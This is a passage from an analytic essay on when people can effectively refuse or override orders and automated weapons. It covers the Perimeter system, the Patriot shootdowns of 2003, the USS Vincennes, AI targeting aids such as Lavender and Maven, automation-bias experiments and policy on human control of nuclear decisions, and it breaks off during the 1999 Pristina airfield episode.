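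Few respondents said they would obey blindly, which is encouraging, but the question was easier than a real decision. Respondents were told that the orders were unlawful, whereas in practice a commander would insist that his order was lawful. They also risked no punishment by saying they would refuse. People are poor judges of how they would behave under authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in the early 1960s, psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would give a stranger the strongest electric shock. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version 26 of the 40 participants gave the strongest one.

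### Who decides what is lawful

Most officers are not lawyers, so their willingness to refuse depends partly on the legal advice they get. In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force and began looking for a new one for the navy, which had a temporary one.

Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks". He also complained that a small group of insiders had traditionally chosen people like themselves for these jobs. He had already argued in his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*, that lawyers' restrictions on when soldiers could shoot had put American troops in danger.

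Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, criticised the dismissals, saying that getting rid of lawyers who might slow you down is what you do when you plan to break the law. Five former defence secretaries, including William Perry and James Mattis, asked Congress to hold hearings and suggested that the dismissals were meant to remove legal limits on the president's power.

Presidents and their defence secretaries are entitled to choose their senior advisers, and an overcautious lawyer can get soldiers killed. The dismissals do not prove that anyone intended to give an unlawful order. But Hegseth gave no example of bad advice from the officers he removed, and their successors know that he regards some legal objections as obstruction. This weakens legal advice as a check on orders, and that check operates earlier and less publicly than a soldier's refusal.

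The dispute became sharper from September 2025, when US forces began killing people on boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. Many outside experts called the strikes illegal, but Justice Department lawyers concluded that they were lawful. Such an official opinion, even if wrong, makes it very hard for a junior officer to claim that an order is patently illegal.

In November six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video reminding service members that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it seditious behaviour, "punishable by death". The administration argued that the video encouraged troops to question lawful orders, and that the six had not named any unlawful order. The lawmakers replied that they had only restated the law.

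The Pentagon took action against one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, because as a retired navy captain he was still subject to military discipline. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pension. The next month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and federal judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the action against Kelly on free-speech grounds.

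Leon's ruling was preliminary and concerned what a retired officer may say about the law. A serving officer has much less freedom to speak, and if he refuses an order, he still has to hope that a court will later agree with him.

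## Human override in automated weapons

Catching an automated weapon's mistakes is part of its operator's job, so an operator who stops the weapon usually isn't disobeying anyone. After an American Patriot missile battery shot down an American fighter in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer who had not stopped it. The Patriot crews had permission to refuse, but they were short of time, independent information and practice. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, officers shot down an airliner after misreporting data that their computer had recorded correctly.

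### Why Perimeter kept a duty crew

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, went on combat duty in 1985. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and credits Colonel Valery Yarynich with getting the troubled system to work. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. After a warning of attack, the leaders hold a conference call and issue the preliminary command, without which the forces physically cannot launch. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, and Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.
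2. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
3. The reserve post fires command missiles, which transmit the launch order directly to individual silos and bypass every headquarters in between.

Perimeter removed most of the people who might have refused. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the silos could have opened even if their crews were dead, and that three duty officers staffed the reserve post.

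Soviet officials also discussed removing the duty officers. In the 1980s they considered an automatic mode that they could switch on in a dangerous period and tell the United States about. This was the kind of automated threat whose appeal Schwartz and Horowitz tested. According to Podvig, the idea had too little support among the leaders and the system never operated this way.

The reasons the Soviets kept a person in the system are partly guesswork. Podvig says that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. A machine that checked only for explosions and lost communications could have mistaken one accidental explosion and a broken communications link for a successful attack, while an officer might have noticed the difference. The designers of the wider command system also wanted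 an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and they studied how many people should take part in the decision.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Yarynich and another Russian, Zheleznyakov, say the system as a whole was also meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, or "to cool down all these hotheads", as Zheleznyakov put it. A leader who knew that somebody would retaliate after his death had less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. Yarynich had helped build Perimeter and had an interest in presenting it as benign, but the logic is sound. This restraint also required officers who would almost certainly launch when the conditions were met. The designers had good reason to want a crew that could recognise a mistake, but not one that had doubts about retaliation.

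It is not known how free the crew was to refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an official who could decline to launch, but Podvig says nobody knows how much autonomy the reserve post had. Each of the three officers had a veto if all of them had to act, but none did if one could launch alone. They would have had little information beyond sensor readings and dead communication lines, and it is unclear how long they could have waited.

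### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, so there is a human in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic makes firing the default, the opposite of the change made by Truman's order of 10 August 1945.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, learned of this origin from one of the contractor's engineers. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each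 step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew.

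The crew had very little with which to check this:

- The Tornado should have answered the battery's electronic query with an encrypted "friend" signal. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

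The computer's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes, so the crew may have spent part of that time on checks. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

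It is not clear whether the crew approved the shot or just failed to prevent it. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The American investigation found no negligence and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

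### The order to make launchers ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a veto point, which failed less than two weeks later.

A Patriot unit reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software design contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, the officer coordinating the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and homed in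 on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. The Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended the reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The director had not meant to fire, so he had to realise what his order had done before he could abort the interceptor.

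### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped them all. In the 1991 war, a software timing error had kept a Patriot battery from intercepting one Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. An operator who blocked every launch in 2003 would have saved three airmen, but might have let missiles kill many more people on the ground.

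The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises. The air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which there were nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

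Patriot's low error rate per flight made the computer look more trustworthy than it was. The system shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but it fired at only 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25% because it also counts an incident in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed part of a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

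The board wanted operators to have more control, but the Air Force had already gone further during the war. After the loss of the F/A-18, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq happened to fire no more missiles, so the new veto did no harm.

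### Supervising a machine and losing the skill to overrule it

Hawley's main argument is that a person who supervises a machine gradually becomes less able to correct it. The machine handles the routine cases, so the operator gets less practice. The remaining cases are the ambiguous ones that the machine handles badly and that demand the most skill. Long quiet periods reduce the operator's attention, and every correct result makes checking seem less necessary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a predictable result.

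When something goes wrong, the operator notices late and has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for an investigation after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Training could slow this decline, but after 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, apparently on the assumption that a more automated weapon needed less skill to operate. The Army's own board later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Rote drill suits a nuclear missile crew, which must carry out orders exactly, but a Patriot operator has to notice when the computer is wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

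Hawley's essay is a personal account and does not measure how much skill crews lost. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the explanation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. It is harder to say how much of the damage came from automation and how much from the Army's decision to cut training.

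The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and begun teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient. The same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

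### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which tracked targets and helped the crew engage them, recorded the whole flight. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the tapes to reconstruct the flight.

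| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 40 | Climbing | The crew reports an Iranian F-14 fighter after a brief military identification signal |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing | Rogers tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
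| About 06:53:45 | 15 | Climbing | A crewman soon begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 9 | Over 13,000 feet | Rogers turns the key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The identification signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, could find no logical explanation for the reports of a descent, because the crewman's own console would have shown a steady climb. Rogers's air defence adviser passed the reports on without looking at the read-out directly in front of him, and said he "had no reason to doubt them".

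Several people might have prevented the shootdown. One officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft could be an airliner, but nobody pursued the suggestion. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the nearby frigate USS Sides identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the launch. Headquarters agreed to Rogers's plan on condition that he warn the aircraft first, which he did, but he got no answer. Rogers had already held back once, at 20 miles, because he had no electronic evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

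Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to fire. Rogers was in a gun battle, with a jammed gun and a ship heeling over in a high-speed turn. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was heading straight for him. Rogers learned of the threat less than five minutes before he had to decide, and Crist estimated that he had under a minute to make the final decision.

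Crowe doubted that the mistaken altitude was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that Crowe had earlier repeated the error in public, saying that the aircraft was diving.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the people who designed Aegis. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and no display showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show climb or descent. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. The airliner's old number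 then went to an American plane landing on a carrier, so a crewman who looked up that number could have correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft.

Better displays might well have prevented the mistake. But if Crist was right about the adviser's console, the correct altitude was already visible there. The Vincennes is a counterexample to the idea that people are there to catch the computer's errors, because the crew trusted each other's reports and did not check them against the machine.

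Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and crews had standing instructions to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". A fully automatic Aegis following those instructions, with a rule to fire on anything that came close and ignored warnings, would also have fired on the airliner.

### The three systems compared

The table applies the four conditions for an effective veto to the people who might have stopped each system.

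| Condition | Perimeter's duty crew | Patriot operators in 2003 | Captain of the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to stop the action | Probably, but their freedom to refuse is unknown | Yes, though the F/A-18's director had to abort a missile already in flight | Yes, by not turning the key |
| Independent information | Little beyond sensors and dead communication lines | Very little for the Tornado crew | Correct data on board, but false reports reached him |
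| Time | Unknown | About a minute for the Tornado; probably less for the F/A-18 | Under five minutes, with less than one for the final decision |
| Willingness to accept the consequences | Unknown | Low, after training to trust the system | He held fire once, then believed his ship was in danger |

Rogers and the crew that shot down the Tornado risked death if they wrongly held fire, whereas a launch officer in a silo risks a damaged career. That danger would push almost anyone towards shooting.

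These cases show that a person can have the authority to stop a weapon, and even the right data, and still not stop it. Like the famous refusals, they can't show how often human override works, because Perimeter never had to launch and an operator who correctly holds fire rarely prompts an inquiry. The day before the Vincennes fired, for example, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting. Nobody has counted such decisions, or the mistaken launches that Patriot crews may have prevented, so we can't calculate from these accidents whether removing the operators would have saved lives.

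## Human approval of advice from AI systems

An officer who must approve each recommendation from an AI system still has a formal veto over it, but he may lack independent information, time to check, or the willingness to overrule the system. Experiments with cadets and military personnel give little support to many critics' fear that soldiers will simply obey the computer. The evidence from recent wars is more limited, but it gives more reason to worry about the pace of the work and how much error commanders are willing to accept.

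AI decision-support systems combine material such as satellite images, intercepted messages and sensor data, then suggest targets or courses of action. They cannot fire weapons, unlike a Patriot battery in automatic mode.

### How approval becomes a formality

An officer can reject only what the system shows him. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. When software filters the choices, some "never appear at all". For someone approving strikes, the most dangerous omission would be evidence against the target, such as a report that a family had moved into the building.

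More people used to handle that evidence before it reached the commander. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used an AI system called Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the 2,000 probably moved information and had no say over strikes, but anyone who handles a file can notice a mistake in it, and with Maven far fewer people handle the files.

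AI systems can also find targets faster than officers can review them carefully. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) uses an example in which human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. An officer who worked 1,800 hours a year on approvals could spend 18 hours on each of 100 targets, but only six minutes on each of 18,000. The army would need about 180 times as many reviewers to keep spending 18 hours on each target.

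Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worries about machines that supply more targets, even if every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back only because they could not find or strike everything. Such machines remove that limit without anyone deciding to be less restrained.

An officer with enough time and information to check a system's advice may still not use them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. This finding fits Hawley's argument about Patriot crews.

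Fear of blame could push an officer to approve a strike or to reject it. If commanders reward speed, an officer who keeps rejecting targets looks like an obstacle, and he may have to explain himself if a man he spared later kills someone. But Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make rejecting a strike the safer choice. Which fear is stronger probably depends on what the officer has seen his superiors punish.

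### Experiments with the public and with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this subject. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

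In most rounds, the participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

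That conclusion goes a bit beyond the data, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. The participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have scored 50%, so they had good reason to listen to advice from almost anyone.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Except for the practice scores, the figures in the table come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

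| Measure | West Point cadets | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the algorithm was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting the algorithm's correct advice, as a share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

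The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice, even after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Military education may be the reason, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI tools had become much more common.

The count in the last row looks wrong, so it may not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44% of rounds. That makes roughly 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the paper's count. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which the algorithm merely agreed with a cadet who was already right, and a cadet who then kept his answer would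 have counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the last row is weak evidence that people distrust machines.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right than the other one. The cadets were trusting a description, and an officer in a real headquarters would also have to rely on somebody else's description of how well the system had performed.

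### Experiments with serving personnel

The best evidence from serving military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026). Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information behind the recommendation. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

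The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a computer made it, but weaker evidence that they check recommendations well. A reviewer who approved nearly everything from human officers and slightly less from the machine would show the same preference and still let most mistakes through. The participants also knew they were in a study, and may have been more careful than they would be after reviewing two hundred targets in one night.

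Explanations did not necessarily make people better judges of the machine's advice. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". But the main measured effect was that people became more willing to accept the advice, which is useful only if the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

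American officers also seem wary. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read invented scenarios in which the army used AI in a large war, then rated how much they trusted the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It was lowest, at 0.47, when the scenario involved the most civilian deaths.

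One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", but even full autonomy scored above the middle of the scale. Lushenko measured officers' attitudes, not their behavior under pressure.

Too little trust can also kill people, if an officer dismisses an accurate warning that a target is a school. Lushenko cites evidence that people and machines working together often perform worse than the better of the two would alone. The Vincennes is a poor example of excessive distrust, though Kahn and colleagues use it as one. They say that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the data that the crew got wrong concerned altitude.

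### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Israel was relying heavily on an AI system called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. *AI at War*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, summarises the report. Lavender analysed behaviour, social networks and other data, and marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. Officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%.

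The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only an Israeli commander can make the final decision to use force.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take more than 6,000 hours, which a large staff could still manage. So if the report is right, the size of the list alone did not require such short reviews, and somebody decided that 20 seconds was enough.

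Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say the report was "likely incorrect" that officers had only seconds to decide. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. This would clear the reviewing officers of automation bias, but their veto would still have been weak. If commanders had already decided that a list with many errors was good enough, an officer who approved names quickly was following policy and had little left to decide. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked.

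The two accounts may be more compatible than they appear, since commanders could have set a loose standard that led reviewers to approve targets quickly. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute, lists other concerns about Israel's systems, including flawed data and a lack of assessments after strikes. Without such assessments, reviewers would have no way to learn which approvals had been mistakes.

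### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States used Maven extensively in its 2026 war alongside Israel against Iran. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report, say Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote in March that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" but that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds".

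If AI saves officers time on collecting information, they could spend more time on each decision or approve more strikes in the same time. The public accounts describe how quickly the information moved and how many targets the forces hit, but give no figures for how long officers looked at each target or how often they rejected one.

On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. That may be right, but the use of AI in the campaign does not show that AI selected the school, or that an officer with more time would have caught the mistake. People have made similar errors without AI when they chose targets from outdated information.

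### What governments have promised

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made the broadest American commitment, promising a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Pranay Vaddi says that Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year. Chris McGuire, who had proposed the idea inside the White House, recalls that Pentagon officials found it odd and that it got through partly because they had "bigger fish to fry".

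In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi was pleased to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting, but he wouldn't call it an agreement. The statement has no means of verification, and both countries keep their military use of AI secret.

Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that became law in December 2024. It says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

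For other weapons, the main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, so it can permit a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further approval. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as national policy in May 2026.

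| Commitment | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human involvement in informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Which actions are critical, and what the person must be able to do |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control of the decision itself | Warning, assessment and advice |
| US defence act, 2024 | Human action in carrying out the decision | How far AI may shape the decision beforehand |
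| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | What counts as appropriate |

The difference between the first two commitments would matter a great deal in a false alarm. The 2022 wording should cover the warning team that reports its confidence to the president at about minute four, but the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on does not necessarily cover it. Under the latter, a government could let a machine assess the alarm and write the list of options, and still truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

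In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out a different gap in the directive, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence and recommend targets. Lavender and Maven would both fall outside it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think these systems have escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that a person who receives advice is still exercising judgement.

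Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges them to train personnel to understand what their systems can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This is sensible, but officers can only apply their training if they have time to do so.

### What the person in the loop can actually do

Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, say that when AI only analyses data and recommends, people remain the decision-makers and their judgement is "active, visible, and attributable". Critics reply that this describes what ought to happen. An approval is easy to attribute because the officer's name is on it, but it is much harder to tell whether he exercised any judgement.

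Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Share of targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Rejects 17% at random | 83% | 83 of 100 | 153 of 900 |
| Checks carefully but makes some mistakes | 83% | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

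All three cases satisfy a rule that a human must approve each target. The second and third also reject the same number of targets, but the second lets through four times as many mistakes as the third. An army that cited its rejection rate as proof of human control could not distinguish between these two cases.

This is why critics want to define a human in the loop by the person's abilities rather than by their presence. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, whom Lushenko quotes, says real oversight requires a person who can make a conscious and informed decision, with adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The person must also have training and time to intervene, and the system must be predictable and properly tested. An effective veto needs much the same conditions anywhere in a chain of command, but here the machine must also be understandable.

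Such a definition could be difficult to apply. Lushenko notes that governments disagree about what phrases such as "meaningful human control" mean and that nobody is sure how to measure such control. A strict standard might also be impossible to meet in an urgent attack, forcing an army to ignore it or give up a weapon that could save its own soldiers. A simple rule that somebody must approve every strike is easy to write down and enforce, but an officer can follow it fully without ever reading what he approves.

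Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will handle technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike is legal. But a strike's legality often depends on those details. An officer who no longer checks the address, the date of the photograph or the source of the report can understand the law correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong building.

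### The case for AI in early warning

McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. He wants the president to keep the decision to launch, but expects AI to be hugely useful in detecting attacks. False alarms create situations in which someone might need to refuse to launch, so a machine that prevented false alarms could do more good than another person with a veto.

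Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways AI could help assess missile warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

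AI advice might have helped in some past false alarms. In June 1980 the numbers on the American warning screens followed no logical pattern, which a computer could have noticed immediately. But the faulty chip was in the equipment that passed the data on, so software that checked only the sensors would have found nothing wrong. Sunlight caused Petrov's false alarm, and a program might have missed the error if its training data had not included that effect.

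Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 false alarms for every real attack. If software removed 90 of the false alarms and never removed a real one, officers would see ten false alarms for each attack. They would have far fewer alarms to examine and could take each more seriously, but about 91% would still be false.

If software screened out false alarms, the remaining ones would be the most convincing, since the software had also classified them as real. Officers would have less practice at dismissing alarms and more reason to believe the software. A program that used the same satellite data as the officer would not give him a second, independent source, however high its confidence rating. Nobody can test the program on a real mass attack, because there has never been one.

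Agahi's main reservation is that recognising a launch is easier than understanding it. A machine might correctly identify five missiles but miss Petrov's observation that five was a strange number to start a nuclear war with.

US Strategic Command already uses these tools for at least part of its work. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helped interpret vast amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who quoted the commander, fears that faster analysis will encourage faster operations and weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them.

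Whether he is right depends partly on what governments do with the time they save. If AI let the warning team give a reliable answer at minute two instead of minute four, the president could have two more minutes to think. Military planners could instead use those minutes to launch sooner, or to make launch on warning possible against missiles with shorter flight times. The president would then be as rushed as before.

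## Arrangements that let a refusal stand

Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989 failed because the leaders who gave him the order could also replace him. Ten years later, the British general Michael Jackson refused an order from NATO's supreme commander and later became head of the British Army. The British government supported Jackson, and the supreme commander lacked the support of his own government.

### Red cards and the airfield at Pristina

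In June 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, Jackson led the alliance's troops into Kosovo. A small Russian force raced them to the airfield at Pristina. General Wesley Clark, the American commander of NATO forces in Europe, wanted Jackson to stop the Russians from taking control of it.

Accounts of the order differ. The Independent's *General Jackson refused orders* reports that Clark asked for an air assault team to seize the airfield before the Russians arrived. The Spectator (1999) describes a plan to block the Russians, and Prishtina Insight, 25 years later, describes an order to evict them. All three mention Jackson's reply that he would not start a third world war.

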